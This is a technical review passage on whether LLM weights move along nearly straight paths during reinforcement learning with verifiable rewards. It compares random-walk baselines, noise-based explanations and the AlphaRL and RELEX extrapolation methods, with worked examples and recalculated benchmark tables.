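All the R² values so far measure how well lines fit the same checkpoints they were fitted to. In *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) instead fitted lines to the rank-one parts of the updates at a run's first ten checkpoints and used them to predict the next five. In tests on four models, R² was below zero for more than half of the parameters, which means the line did worse than a constant equal to the average of the five later values. For some parameters, R² was below −0.5.

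That is a demanding comparison, because the forecaster doesn't know the later average. Suppose a weight has risen by about 1 unit per checkpoint, so the line predicts 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 for the next five. The weight pauses briefly, then rises at the same rate as before, and its true values are 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13. Every prediction is too high by 2, so the squared errors add up to 20. The squared distances from the true average of 11 add up to 10, so R² is 1 − 20/10 = −1, even though the line predicted the direction and speed correctly. A negative R² over five nearby checkpoints can go with a fairly good forecast of where the weight is heading.

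Still, the experiment shows that a good fit within a window does not carry over to the checkpoints just after it. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who fitted whole runs, or Wei and colleagues, who averaged over whole tensors. The studies also measure different quantities, and the rank-one part of an update can rotate from one checkpoint to the next even if the weights move smoothly. Chen and colleagues conclude that forecasting needs a curve, and their method, NExt, learns one. But if the errors come from random movement after the window, a curve can't predict them either.

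The same group measured the relative size of the rank-one part by dividing the largest singular value by the sum of all the singular values. This ratio rose in the early part of training. It rose further when they trained with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. Part of that difference arises because their LoRA updates could have at most 64 nonzero singular values, whereas an ordinary update to a large matrix can have thousands, so each LoRA value starts with a larger share of the total.

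### What pure noise would look like

To judge whether these figures show a regular path, we need to know what they would be for a path with no direction. An economics paper, *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (Nelson and Kang, 1984), showed that fitting a line to a random walk gives an R² of about 0.44 on average, however long the series is. Each step of a random walk is independent of the ones before, so there is no trend to find, but a line still fits because the walk usually ends some way from where it began. Standard tests for a trend are strongly biased towards finding one in such data.

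By this standard, the individual weights measured by Wang and colleagues show a real trend, since every RL run had a median R² far above 0.44. The same is true of the token probabilities. The SFT run's median of 0.426 is about what a random walk would give.

The trajectory direction needs a different baseline, because SVD finds whatever direction fits best. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) studied principal component analysis (PCA), a close relative of SVD. They proved that the first few components of a high-dimensional random walk contain most of its variance, even though the walk has no preferred direction. Earlier studies of real networks had found over 80% of the variance in the first two components, and some researchers had plotted these components to visualize training.

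The calculation below applies the same idea to RELEX, the method of Wei and colleagues. It does not come from any of the papers. It assumes that every weight in a tensor moves by a random amount at each step, independently of the other weights and of all earlier steps, and that the typical step size σ is constant. If the tensor has a very large number of weights, d, any two steps are almost exactly perpendicular.

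The updates are not perpendicular, because they share steps. The update at step 500 contains every movement made by step 250. For the updates at steps s and t, the inner product is

Δₛ·Δₜ ≈ dσ² × min(s, t)

The cosine of the angle between the updates at steps s and t, where s is the earlier step, is √(s/t). A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For steps 250 and 500 it is 0.71. All the updates point partly in the same direction simply because later ones include the earlier ones.

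For a window of T steps, SVD of the stacked updates comes down to finding the eigenvectors of this table of inner products. When T is large, the kth part has

coefficient at step t ∝ sin[(2k − 1)πt / 2T]

share of variance = 8 / [(2k − 1)²π²]

The first part's share is 8/π², or 81%. The next four have 9.0%, 3.2%, 1.7% and 1.0%, so the first holds 84% of the variance within the top five. (Ordinary PCA subtracts the average position before it looks for directions, which lowers the first share to 6/π², or 61%. RELEX measures from the starting checkpoint and doesn't do this.)

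The first coefficient follows the first quarter of a sine wave, which rises all the way and bends only gently. A line fits it with

R² = 12(4/π² − 1/π)² / (1/2 − 4/π²) ≈ 0.96

A random walk in many dimensions thus looks both rank-one and nearly linear, by the same measures that Wei and colleagues used.

The baseline also gives the error of a forecast. Suppose RELEX sees only the first T steps and predicts step t. All later steps are perpendicular to the direction it found, so the cosine between the predicted update and the true one is

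(2√2/π) × √(T/t)

With T = 75 and t = 500, this is 0.90 × 0.39 = 0.35. The forecast also goes too far, because the fitted line rises in proportion to t while a random walk's distance from its start grows only with √t. The ratio of the predicted update's size to the true one's is

(2√2/π) × (0.115 + 1.044 t/T) / √(t/T)

where 0.115 and 1.044 are the intercept and slope of the line through the quarter sine, as fractions of its final height. At step 500 the ratio is 2.47.

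Wei and colleagues measured the same quantities on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with the same 75-step window.

| Quantity | Random walk | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| First part's share of the top five | 84% | 81.4% (one tensor) |
| R² of the first coefficient over the run | 0.96 | above 0.98 (most tensors) |
| Cosine between forecast and true update, step 100 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Cosine, step 500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
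| Size of forecast relative to true update, step 100 | 1.17 | 1.26 |
| Relative size, step 500 | 2.47 | 2.70 |

The agreement is close, even though the calculation has no adjustable numbers. It also holds in a second test, where Wei and colleagues computed the trajectory direction from all 500 steps and compared it with the updates along the way. The cosine rose from 0.50 at step 100 to 0.91, with a peak near step 400. For a random walk, it would rise from 0.62 to about 0.96, peak shortly before step 400, and fall to 0.90 at the end. If the path were straight with some noise around it, there would be no reason to expect a peak before the end.

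The baseline shows that an R² of 0.98 and a dominant first component are weak evidence of a predictable path, but it doesn't prove that the run was a random walk. Real steps are not all the same size, and AdamW carries some of each step over into the next, so the assumptions hold only roughly. A path that turned slowly and steadily could also end up at a cosine of 0.35 with its early direction. The measured R² is also a little higher than the baseline's. If a steady movement caused the excess, it would account for about a third of the final update's squared size, and the forecast's cosine at step 500 should have been about 0.41.

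Cai and colleagues' R² has a similar problem. They used partial least squares to fit each checkpoint's accuracy to the direction of its rank-one part. This method finds the combination of a vector's entries that varies most closely with accuracy, then fits a line. The paper gives an average R² of 0.914, and their conference slides put it above 0.96. The fit is to accuracy rather than to time, and it can use thousands of entries. If accuracy rises steadily and the entries follow independent random walks, the same procedure gives an R² of about 0.99. Nelson and Kang warned of a related effect, in which two unrelated random walks appear correlated even after their trends have been removed.

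However, the rank-one part of the update matrix is larger than noise alone would produce. Cai and colleagues measured it at 19.3% of the total size, compared with about 3% in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent random numbers. Noise makes each individual update look complicated, even though it makes the path look simple over time, so the row-and-column structure within an RL update must come from something else. The reward is an obvious candidate.

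### Drift plus noise

The simplest picture that fits most of these results is a steady drift with a random walk added to it:

θₜ − θ₀ = tμ + noise

Here μ is the average movement per step, which is constant throughout the run, and the noise has a typical size of σ√t for each weight. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that three image classifiers, ranging from a linear model to the large ResNet-50, moved roughly this way during training.

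Drift grows in proportion to time, while noise grows with the square root of time. If a weight's drift per step is a tenth of the typical noise per step, the two are equal after 100 steps, and drift is twice as large after 400. A long run therefore looks straighter than a short one, and the slope of a line fitted to a short window depends heavily on chance. This would explain why Wang and colleagues found straight paths over whole runs while Chen and colleagues got poor predictions from ten early checkpoints.

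The picture does not resolve one disagreement. A typical weight would have an R² of 0.8 only if drift carried it 1.5 to 2 times as far as noise by the end of the run, but the cosine of 0.35 that Wei and colleagues measured allows much less drift. Their run used a different model and different data from the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, and it may also have been shorter, which would reduce drift's share of the movement. Measuring R² and the cosine on the same run would show whether the picture needs changing.

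Even a small drift can account for most of what a model learns. Suppose a unit adds up 4,096 inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If the weights change in a coordinated way, so that every change pushes the sum in the same direction, their combined effect is 4,096 times the effect of one change, compared with about 64 times if the changes are random and mostly cancel. Every weight's movement counts equally in cosine and R², but the model's behaviour depends far more on coordinated movement.

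The RELEX forecast for step 500 was a poor prediction of the weights. Its update had an average cosine of 0.35 with the true update and was on average 2.70 times as large. Multiplying these averages gives 0.95, so the forecast moved about as far in the true direction as the real run did, but it also moved about two and a half times that distance at right angles to it. Yet the forecast model solved 71.6% of MATH problems, compared with 71.5% for the fully trained model and 48.2% for the base model.

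A random walk would not have produced that result. It can reproduce the shares, cosines and sizes in the table, but there is no reason to expect random changes to a model's starting weights to make it solve more problems. Some part of the early movement must have pointed towards better answers, and RELEX must have captured enough of it in 75 steps. Distinguishing that part from the noise around it requires building the extrapolated model and testing its behavior, because geometry alone is not enough.

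## Why might the path be nearly straight?

A run follows a nearly straight path only if the average update to its weights keeps the same direction for hundreds of steps. There is no obvious reason to expect this in RLVR, where the model generates its own training text and the data therefore change whenever the weights do. In *Not All Steps are Informative*, the first version of their paper on linear dynamics, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued that much of the straightness came from the optimizer, AdamW. In the current version, they reject that explanation and attribute the straightness to noise in the reward.

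### Noise that cancels and drift that adds up

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, so much of the training signal for any one pattern is noise. Over many answers, the signal mostly cancels out for irrelevant patterns and adds up for patterns that are slightly more common in correct answers. Only frequent patterns accumulate signal fast enough to stand out from the noise.

The path may be nearly straight because a few frequent patterns set its direction early and keep it. Suppose a model solves half its problems, so right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If answers containing a certain pattern are right 52% of the time, the pattern gets an average push of 0.04. After n such answers, the pushes add up to about 0.04n, with random variation of about √n, so the average push outweighs the randomness once n passes 625. A typical batch in these experiments had 2,048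 answers (128 prompts with 16 answers each). A pattern found in half the answers passes 625 in the first batch, while one that appears once per batch needs 625 batches. In SFT, every token is a target, so rare patterns also get a consistent push, and the path bends as the model learns some patterns and moves on to others.

Gradient measurements suggest that single RL steps are very noisy. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared each step's gradient with AdamW's momentum, a running average of recent gradients, and found a cosine of 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RL. They attribute the low value to the changing data, which make old gradients out of date, but noise within each batch would have the same effect. Testing larger batches could distinguish these explanations, since averaging over more answers reduces noise but does not stop the data from changing.

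Wang and colleagues found that single gradients had a correlation below 0.03 with the main direction of the run. This shows that the gradients are noisy, but it isn't evidence of drift. Each step of a random walk without drift also has a small cosine with the total displacement, about 0.03 for a walk of 1,100 steps.

### The theorem and its assumption

Let φ(τ) be the gradient of the log-probability of an answer τ, which is the direction in weight space that makes τ more likely fastest. Let v be the average of φ over the right answers that the starting model writes, and p the share of answers that the current model gets right. The theorem of Wang and colleagues states that near the starting checkpoint

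GRPO gradient ≈ √(p/(1−p)) · v

with an error that grows at most roughly in proportion to the distance from θ0. Training therefore keeps pushing in one fixed direction, towards the starting model's own right answers, and only the strength of the push varies. The factor √(p/(1−p)) is 0.5 when p is 0.2, 1 when p is 0.5, and 2 when p is 0.8. The proof simplifies GRPO by using one success rate for all prompts and leaving out the limits on how far a batch can move the model.

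It also assumes "lazy training", meaning the weights move so little that the gradients φ hardly change. Formally, φ changes by at most κ times the weights' distance from θ0, and κ times the radius of the region considered is much less than 1.

The lazy-training assumption already gives most of the conclusion that the path is nearly straight. With or without it, the simplified GRPO gradient is exactly √(p/(1−p)) times the average of φ over the *current* model's right answers, so its direction is fixed if that average is fixed. Lazy training assumes that each answer's φ is nearly constant, and the proof adds that the mix of right answers also changes slowly near the start.

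Lazy training would make the SFT path straight as well, since the SFT gradient is an average of φ over a fixed set of examples. So the theorem can't explain why RL and SFT differ, unless RL stays in the lazy region and SFT leaves it. The theorem also has no noise term, so it doesn't formalize the noise account.

A model with a single weight shows that the result holds only near the start of training. Let the probability p of a right answer be a logistic function of the weight, so φ for a right answer is 1 − p. If training starts at p = 0.2, then v = 0.8. When p reaches 0.8, the formula predicts a gradient of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, but the true gradient is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, the same as at the start.

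The weights may move at a changing pace even if their direction is fixed. *PRISM* (2026) tracked the weights of two models, Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H, from step 20 to step 960 of RL. Most of the movement away from the start came in the first 200 to 400 steps, after which the distance levelled off. By step 400, a steady drift would have covered only 42% of the final distance, and a random walk 65%. The plateau could come from a falling learning rate or from a reward signal that weakens as the model solves more of its problems.

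### Three explanations that Wang and colleagues rejected

The path might look nearly straight only because the learning rate is small, since any smooth path looks straight over a short enough distance. However, raising RL's learning rate tenfold hardly changed the median R² for single weights. The SFT run's learning rate was a hundred times higher still, so the obvious missing experiment is to run SFT at RL's learning rate.

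The path was almost as straight with plain gradient descent (SGD) as with AdamW, which is some evidence that AdamW isn't the cause. AdamW was a plausible cause because it divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient, which could turn an uneven push into steady movement. However, Mukherjee and colleagues found that SGD matched AdamW's accuracy in RL while visibly changing as few as 0.01% of the weights, compared with about 10% for AdamW. The R² figures leave out unchanged weights, so the SGD median may describe a tiny, unusual minority. The learning rate of the SGD run behind that median is also unclear, because the paper's results table gives 0.000001 and its appendix gives a range of 0.1 to 1. The higher range is more plausible, since SGD needs a much larger rate than AdamW.

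The last possible explanation was that earlier SFT had prepared the models for a smooth RL run. Wang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO without first running SFT themselves, and got a median of 0.868, the highest of their twelve RL runs. They call Qwen3-8B a base model, but Qwen uses that name for the post-trained version and calls the base model Qwen3-8B-Base. If they used the post-trained version, the test does not rule out earlier SFT as the explanation.

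### Adding noise to SFT

If noise in the reward straightens the path of RL training, adding noise to SFT should straighten its path too. Wang and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, they flipped the sign of the loss for randomly chosen tokens, so that training pushed the model away from those tokens. In the second, they chose one sign for each whole example and cut the example off at a random point, which is closer to how RL rewards a whole answer.

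The median R² rose from 0.426 to 0.582 with token noise and to 0.568 with sequence noise, then fell with more noise. The noise account predicts both the rise and the fall. Moderate noise masks the rare patterns that bend the path, but too much also masks the frequent ones, leaving something like a random walk.

This is the most direct evidence for the account, but the gain closes only about half the gap to the least straight RL run, whose median was 0.732. Noise also slows learning, because flipping a quarter of the signs halves the average push. The model may therefore not have got as far along a path that bends later. Comparing noisy and clean runs at the same accuracy would test this.

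### Why the outputs move linearly too

A network multiplies its weights by inputs that are themselves the outputs of earlier layers, so straight movement in the weights need not produce straight movement in the outputs. Take one layer, y = Wx, and let both its weights and its inputs change at a constant rate, so that W = W₀ + W′t and x = x₀ + x′t. Then

y = W₀x₀ + (W′x₀ + W₀x′)t + W′x′t²

The last term, which is quadratic, bends the output's path, but it is small because it is the product of two small changes. If a weight of 2 and an input of 3 each grow by 1%, their product rises from 6 to 6.1206. The linear term contributes 0.12 of that increase and the quadratic term 0.0006.

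Wang and colleagues measured these terms in a real layer and found that the quadratic one was small throughout. Most of the change in the layer's output came from the change in its input, which carries the accumulated effects of all earlier layers. The activations (the outputs of individual units) had R² values close to 1 in every layer but the first. These values were higher than those for single weights, probably because noise cancels when many weights are summed, as it does along the trajectory direction. The quadratic term grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so the argument weakens as they move further.

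### RL's Razor

Another account comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which argues that, among all the ways to solve a task, RL tends towards the one that changes the starting model's behaviour least. The paper measures this change by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart.

Suppose a model gives a right answer A with probability 0.3, another right answer B with probability 0.1, and wrong answers otherwise. The always-right model closest to it in KL divergence keeps A and B in the same proportion, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. Its divergence from the original is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. SFT on examples that all use B would lead to a model that always answers B, whose divergence is ln 10, or about 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong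 reward converges to the closest always-right model.

Another experiment tested which feature of RL keeps the model close to its starting point. An algorithm that trained only on the model's own right answers stayed about as close as GRPO did, while one that trained on both right and wrong answers from outside sources behaved like SFT. The model therefore stayed close because it trained on its own text, not because it learned from mistakes.

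This fits the theorem of Wang and colleagues well. The closest model is the starting model with its wrong answers removed, and v is the direction that makes the right answers more likely. The endpoint is therefore fixed from the start. But the path to it can still bend even if the endpoint is nearby, and closeness in behaviour is only loosely related to distance in weights. Wei and colleagues mention RL's Razor as a possible reason why RL updates are simple, but Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates with every algorithm they checked, including RL.

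### Updates that touch few weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after training and found that RL left 68.5% to 96% of weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15%. The changed weights were spread across nearly all the matrices, and the updates had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. When the team repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same model. The model's own text mattered here too, since SFT on correct answers sampled from the model left about 90% of weights unchanged.

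Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. A weight of 0.02 must move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes, which takes roughly 60 steps in the same direction at a learning rate of 0.000001. The optimizer keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small movements accumulate. In one GRPO run on a 30-billion-parameter model, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that an update changed all but 0.54% of the weights in that copy. Shenfeld and colleagues trained entirely in 32-bit precision and got the same performance with no sparsity.

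Rounding also affects the evidence for straight paths. The random-walk baseline of 0.44 is an average, and walks that happen to end far from their start look much straighter. If all the weights followed random walks and rounding hid the 80% that ended nearest to where they began, the visible 20% would have a typical R² of nearly 0.8 (calculated here from the random-walk model, not taken from the papers). A baseline of 0.44 is therefore too low for medians that leave out unchanged weights. The SFT run, with its much larger learning rate, probably had few hidden weights, so the contrast with RL may be exaggerated.

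Weights hidden by rounding are unlikely to explain the whole trend. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the apparent sparsity largely disappears at higher learning rates, but the median R² barely changed when Wang and colleagues raised their learning rate tenfold. The token probabilities, which rounding does not hide, also followed straight lines.

### Updates off the principal directions

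Zhu and colleagues argue that sparsity is a side effect of where RL moves the weights. A pretrained matrix has principal directions, the largest parts of its SVD, which have the most influence on what it computes. (These are different from the rank-one part in AlphaRL, which is the largest part of the *update*.) In their theory, each RL step can change the model's behaviour only slightly, and the structure of the pretrained network steers the step away from the principal directions towards flatter ones, where changing the weights has less effect. Rounding then hides the smallest changes, which makes the update look sparse.

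Their measurements show that RL leaves the large singular values and their directions nearly unchanged, while SFT shifts both. In five RL runs from one model, with different data and algorithms, the changed weights overlapped more than expected by chance. In the one block for which they list figures, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% by chance.

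To test whether the network's structure was the cause, they rotated the weights of certain layers without changing the model's outputs. The overlap in those layers fell to chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because rotation changes what each position in the matrix represents, so the positions would stop matching even if the update had the same effect on the model. A freezing experiment is more convincing, because training only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, closely reproduced normal RL, while training only the principal weights worked worst.

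This account could explain why the theorem's assumption of lazy training would hold. In a flat direction, the gradient changes slowly as the weights move, which is close to the definition of lazy training. However, Zhu and colleagues used the principal weights as a proxy for curvature, because measuring curvature directly would have taken too much computation.

### Experiments that would tell the accounts apart

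These explanations can all be partly right, but they predict different results for training methods that share only some of RLVR's features. On-policy distillation is a good test because, like RLVR, it trains the model on its own text, but it gives a precise signal for every token. Its path should bend more than RLVR's if noise in the reward straightens the path, but should be about as straight if the cause is training on the model's own text. In Cai and colleagues' rank-one results, on-policy distillation falls between RL and SFT, but they measured single updates rather than the path.

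The reverse test is SFT on answers written by a model that has finished RL. The signal is precise and the text comes from another model, but the destination is close to the start. In a small image-classification task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that this kind of training caused no more forgetting than RL did. If its path were straight, that would favour the closeness of the destination over a noisy signal as the explanation.

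Comparing RL runs that train only principal weights with runs that train only the others could test the off-principal account. Zhu and colleagues have already done both kinds of run, so fitting lines to the saved checkpoints would show whether the principal-only path bends more. All these tests would need matched learning rates and 32-bit checkpoints, and would need to include the weights that didn't change.

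## How does AlphaRL forecast the end of a run from its beginning?

AlphaRL takes checkpoints from the first part of an RL run, finds how the rank-one part of each matrix's update changes as the model's accuracy rises, and constructs the update expected at a higher accuracy. In the conference version of their paper, Cai and colleagues report that it makes training up to 2.5 times faster while retaining more than 96% of the reasoning performance. They tested AlphaRL on six models. The paper as a whole covers 13 models and 10 training algorithms, including SFT and distillation runs used for comparison.

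### From checkpoints to a forecast

AlphaRL treats each weight matrix separately. At every early checkpoint, it computes the matrix's update since the start of training and finds the rank-one part, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. When the matrix receives an input h, this part adds σ₁(v₁·h)u₁ to the output, so v₁ determines which inputs trigger the change and u₁ is the direction added. AlphaRL forecasts u₁ and keeps v₁ fixed.

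Because u₁ always has length 1, it carries no information about the size of the update. AlphaRL therefore multiplies it by σ₁ and by the factor that enlarges the rank-one part to the size of the whole update. That factor is the update's size divided by σ₁, so σ₁ cancels:

û = ‖ΔW‖ u₁

The vector û gets its direction from the largest part of the update but its length from all the parts, noise included.

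The next step relates û to accuracy. û usually has thousands of entries, far more than there are checkpoints, so ordinary regression would have infinitely many perfect fits. Partial least squares (PLS) instead reduces each checkpoint's û to a single score. It rescales each entry to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, weights it by how closely it varies with accuracy, and adds up the weighted entries. It then fits a straight line relating score to accuracy.

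To make a forecast, the user chooses a target accuracy, finds the matching score on the line, and works back to a vector. Cai and colleagues describe this last step only as "inversion", though many vectors have the same score. The standard solution changes each entry in proportion to the change in score, at the rate estimated from the observed checkpoints. AlphaRL then multiplies the vector by v₁ᵀ, presumably from the last of those checkpoints, to get the predicted update, and adds this to the base model's matrix.

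### A toy forecast

Suppose û has only two entries, and three early checkpoints score 40%, 48% and 56% on a benchmark where the fully trained model scores 80%. Their relative accuracies are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

| Checkpoint | û | û minus its mean | Score | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | −3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (2, 3) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.7 |

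Both entries have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so rescaling only subtracts 2. The first entry's covariance with accuracy is twice the second's, so it gets twice the weight, and the score is 2 × first + second. The best line is

relative accuracy = 0.6 + score/28

with an R² of 0.89. A target of 1 requires a score of 11.2. At the three checkpoints, each extra point of score went with 5/14 more of the first entry and 4/14 more of the second, so the entries move 4 and 3.2 above their means. The forecast is û = (6, 5.2), about 2.2 times as long as the last observed vector. If v₁ᵀ is (0.6, 0.8), the predicted update has rows (3.6, 4.8) and (3.12, 4.16).

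Working backwards makes AlphaRL extrapolate most aggressively where the fit is worst. Fitting a separate line for each entry against accuracy would give (6, 4), because the second entry followed accuracy only loosely. PLS inversion pushes this noisy entry further, to 5.2. In general, inversion moves the score 1/R² times as far as predicting it directly from accuracy would, so a matrix with an R² of 0.5 moves twice as far.

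### Results

The main tests used Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on a set of maths problems with DAPO, GRPO or RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Each run stopped once the average reward had not improved for five steps in a row. Cai and colleagues then tested four more models with DAPO. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks: two years of the AIME competition, MATH-500, Minerva, GSM8K and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These averages are recalculated because several of those printed in the paper don't match the individual scores. The "remaining gain" is the fully trained model's score minus the last observed checkpoint's score.

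| Run | Fully trained | First 10% of run, before → after AlphaRL | Remaining gain recovered | First 40% of run, before → after AlphaRL | Remaining gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 53.4 | 40.5 → 46.5 | 46% | 46.2 → 53.3 | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 51.5 | 39.4 → 43.0 | 30% | 45.3 → 49.0 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B, RLOO | 51.2 | 39.1 → 43.7 | 39% | 46.4 → 48.5 | 44% |
| Qwen3-14B, DAPO | 60.9 | 46.3 → 49.7 | 23% | 54.2 → 59.8 | 85% |
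| GLM-4-9B, DAPO | 59.3 | 43.6 → 48.7 | 32% | 53.3 → 58.2 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DAPO | 73.7 | 62.3 → 64.7 | 21% | 69.7 → 73.3 | 90% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, DAPO | 56.5 | 40.2 → 43.7 | 22% | 51.1 → 56.4 | 98% |

AlphaRL improved the average score in every case. Starting from 40% of a DAPO run, it recovered at least 82% of the remaining gain. With GRPO and RLOO on the same 8-billion-parameter model, it recovered only about half. Each row covers only one run, so the difference could be due to chance, but Cai and colleagues say that AlphaRL's effectiveness depends on the design and stability of the RL algorithm.

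The GRPO and RLOO forecasts both reach 95% of the fully trained score, which looks much better, but the checkpoints they started from already had 88% and 91% of that score without any extrapolation. The paper's figure of more than 96% is right as an average over the three algorithms, because DAPO's near-perfect result raises the average.

The 2.5-times speedup comes from stopping at 40% of the steps, and it applies in full only if the forecast matches the finished model. A fairer measure compares that 40% with the share of the run that ordinary training would need to reach the forecast's score. If a run's gains slow down over time, as they usually do, GRPO would reach 49.0 by about 75% of the run at the latest, and RLOO would reach 48.5 by about 66%. The speedup is then at most 1.9 times for GRPO and 1.7 times for RLOO.

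These figures also exclude the compute needed to measure accuracy. PLS needs a MATH-500 score for each early checkpoint it uses. The main evaluation sampled 32 answers per question, and at that rate each checkpoint requires 16,000 answers. That is about four times as many as a GRPO training step with 512 prompts and eight answers each, and generating answers takes much of the compute in RL. Sampling fewer answers or using only a few checkpoints would take less compute, but the line would then be fitted to noisier scores or fewer points.

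Every forecast aimed at the end of the run, but the early ones fell short. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the forecast from 10% of the run scored 49.7, close to the 49.9 of the real checkpoint at 20%. The forecast from 20% scored 53.5, which the run itself reached between 30% and 40%. In these cases AlphaRL matched the result of roughly twice as much training. The forecast from 10% of the 8-billion-parameter DAPO run did better, slightly beating the real checkpoint at 40%.

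### What the early part of a run teaches

Some of what AlphaRL extrapolates may be a change in how answers begin. When Cai and colleagues had the base model continue from the first 20 tokens of a rank-one model's answers, it came close to the fully trained model's accuracy. The tokens that the trained model chose but the base model would not have ranked first commonly included "Alright" and "Let" at the start of an answer, and "But" and "Wait" at later turning points.

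The benchmark scores also suggest that part of the early gain in AlphaRL's experiments came from getting the model to use abilities it already had, in a format that the checker accepted. After 10% of training, the three Qwen3-8B runs scored between 57% and 70% on MATH-500, below the 73.9% that Wei and colleagues measured on the full MATH test set for the same base model with no RL. The two groups evaluated the model differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. A steady shift towards a better format should be easier to extrapolate than a series of new skills.

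### Choosing the target accuracy

Forecasting from accuracy has two advantages over forecasting from the step number. If training slows because the learning rate falls, for example, the relation between weights and accuracy may stay the same even though the relation between weights and step number changes. The user also doesn't need to know how many steps the run would have taken.

But the user does need to know how good the model would have become. Cai and colleagues define relative accuracy as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy, and they set the target to 1. Taken literally, this means the run has to be finished before AlphaRL can forecast it. In the toy example, a user who guessed a final accuracy of 70% instead of 80% would get a forecast of (4.75, 4.2), and one who guessed 90% would get (7.25, 6.2). Alternatively, the target may have been 100% on MATH-500, which requires no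 knowledge of the finished run but is well above what any of the Qwen3-8B runs achieved. Either way, someone has to choose the target, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that AlphaRL needs no hyperparameter tuning.

MATH-500 supplied the accuracies for the fit and is also one of the benchmarks in the results, but there is no consistent sign that this inflated the scores. From 40% of the GRPO run, AlphaRL recovered all of the remaining gain on MATH-500 and half of it on the other five benchmarks. With DAPO, it recovered less on MATH-500 (87%) than on the others (100%).

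With an explicit target, we can also check how well the forecasts are calibrated. Models predicted from the first 10% of a run reached 94% of the fully trained MATH-500 score with DAPO, 86% with GRPO and 77% with RLOO. In their conference presentation, Cai and colleagues suggest using rank-one predictability to monitor training and detect anomalous updates early. A monitor based on these forecasts would have to allow for shortfalls of up to 23% in normal runs.

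### When the leading direction turns

AlphaRL computes a new SVD at every checkpoint, and the largest part at one checkpoint may not correspond to the largest part at the next. Suppose a two-by-two update has 10 and 9.9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its leading u is (1, 0). If the 9.9 grows to 10.1 by the next checkpoint, the leading u becomes (0, 1). A change of 0.2 in one weight has turned u by 90 degrees, which would enter the PLS fit as a large movement.

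The risk depends on how much larger the first singular value is than the second. In the DAPO runs, the leading part accounts for only about a fifth of the update's size, so it may sometimes stop being the largest. An implementation also has to align the signs of u₁ and v₁ across checkpoints before fitting anything, because reversing both leaves their product unchanged and an SVD program may return either version. Even with aligned signs, v₁ can rotate during training, but AlphaRL combines a forecast for u with a v₁ from early in the run.

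Wei and colleagues avoid both problems in RELEX by fitting one direction to all the observed checkpoints. In their comparison, AlphaRL also had a lower average score than ExPO and two-checkpoint weight extrapolation on all three models.

### Which modules are most predictable

Cai and colleagues found that the fit between u₁ and accuracy varied widely across the network. R² was highest in the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, especially in the middle and upper layers. It was generally lower in the attention matrices, which control how information moves between tokens. The researchers suggest that the upper layers receive a cleaner reward signal because they are closer to its source.

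Part of the difference between MLP and attention could come from the number of entries in u₁. PLS fits a longer vector more easily because it can combine more entries into a score that tracks accuracy. In many current models, two of the three MLP matrices produce much longer outputs than the attention matrices. But vector length can't explain the difference between lower and upper layers, since the matrices usually have the same shapes in every layer.

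To test whether R² identifies the modules that matter, Cai and colleagues ranked all the modules by R² and took overlapping groups, each about a third of the total. For each group, they added only its modules' rank-one updates to the base model. Accuracy fell gradually from the groups with the highest R² to those with the lowest.

The AlphaRL paper concludes that R² measures a module's contribution to reasoning. But the high-R² groups probably contained more MLP matrices, which hold most of the weights in a typical language model, so those groups may simply have changed more of the network. Comparing groups with equal numbers of weights and the same mix of module types would distinguish between the two explanations. If R² still predicted accuracy, AlphaRL could extrapolate only the well-fitted modules and leave the rest at their last observed values, which would also limit the damage from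 inversion.

### How far to go in the rank-one direction

When Cai and colleagues varied the size of the rank-one part of a finished run's update, accuracy peaked with that part at about 0.7 times the size of the full update. In the DAPO runs, this is about 3.6 times the part's size at the end of training. The test model lacked all the other parts of the update, several of which also help with reasoning, so the enlarged rank-one part was probably compensating for them. The result doesn't show that training should have continued that far in the rank-one direction, because the best multiple could be much closer to 1 with the other parts present.

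The peak is a reason to be careful with ambitious targets in AlphaRL. An accurate forecast of the finished run would be about as large as the full update, which is already slightly past the peak. A target of 1.1 would produce an even longer vector. The fitted line would predict higher accuracy for that vector, because the line comes from a stage when accuracy was still rising and can't level off, but the scaling test gives no reason to expect that improvement.

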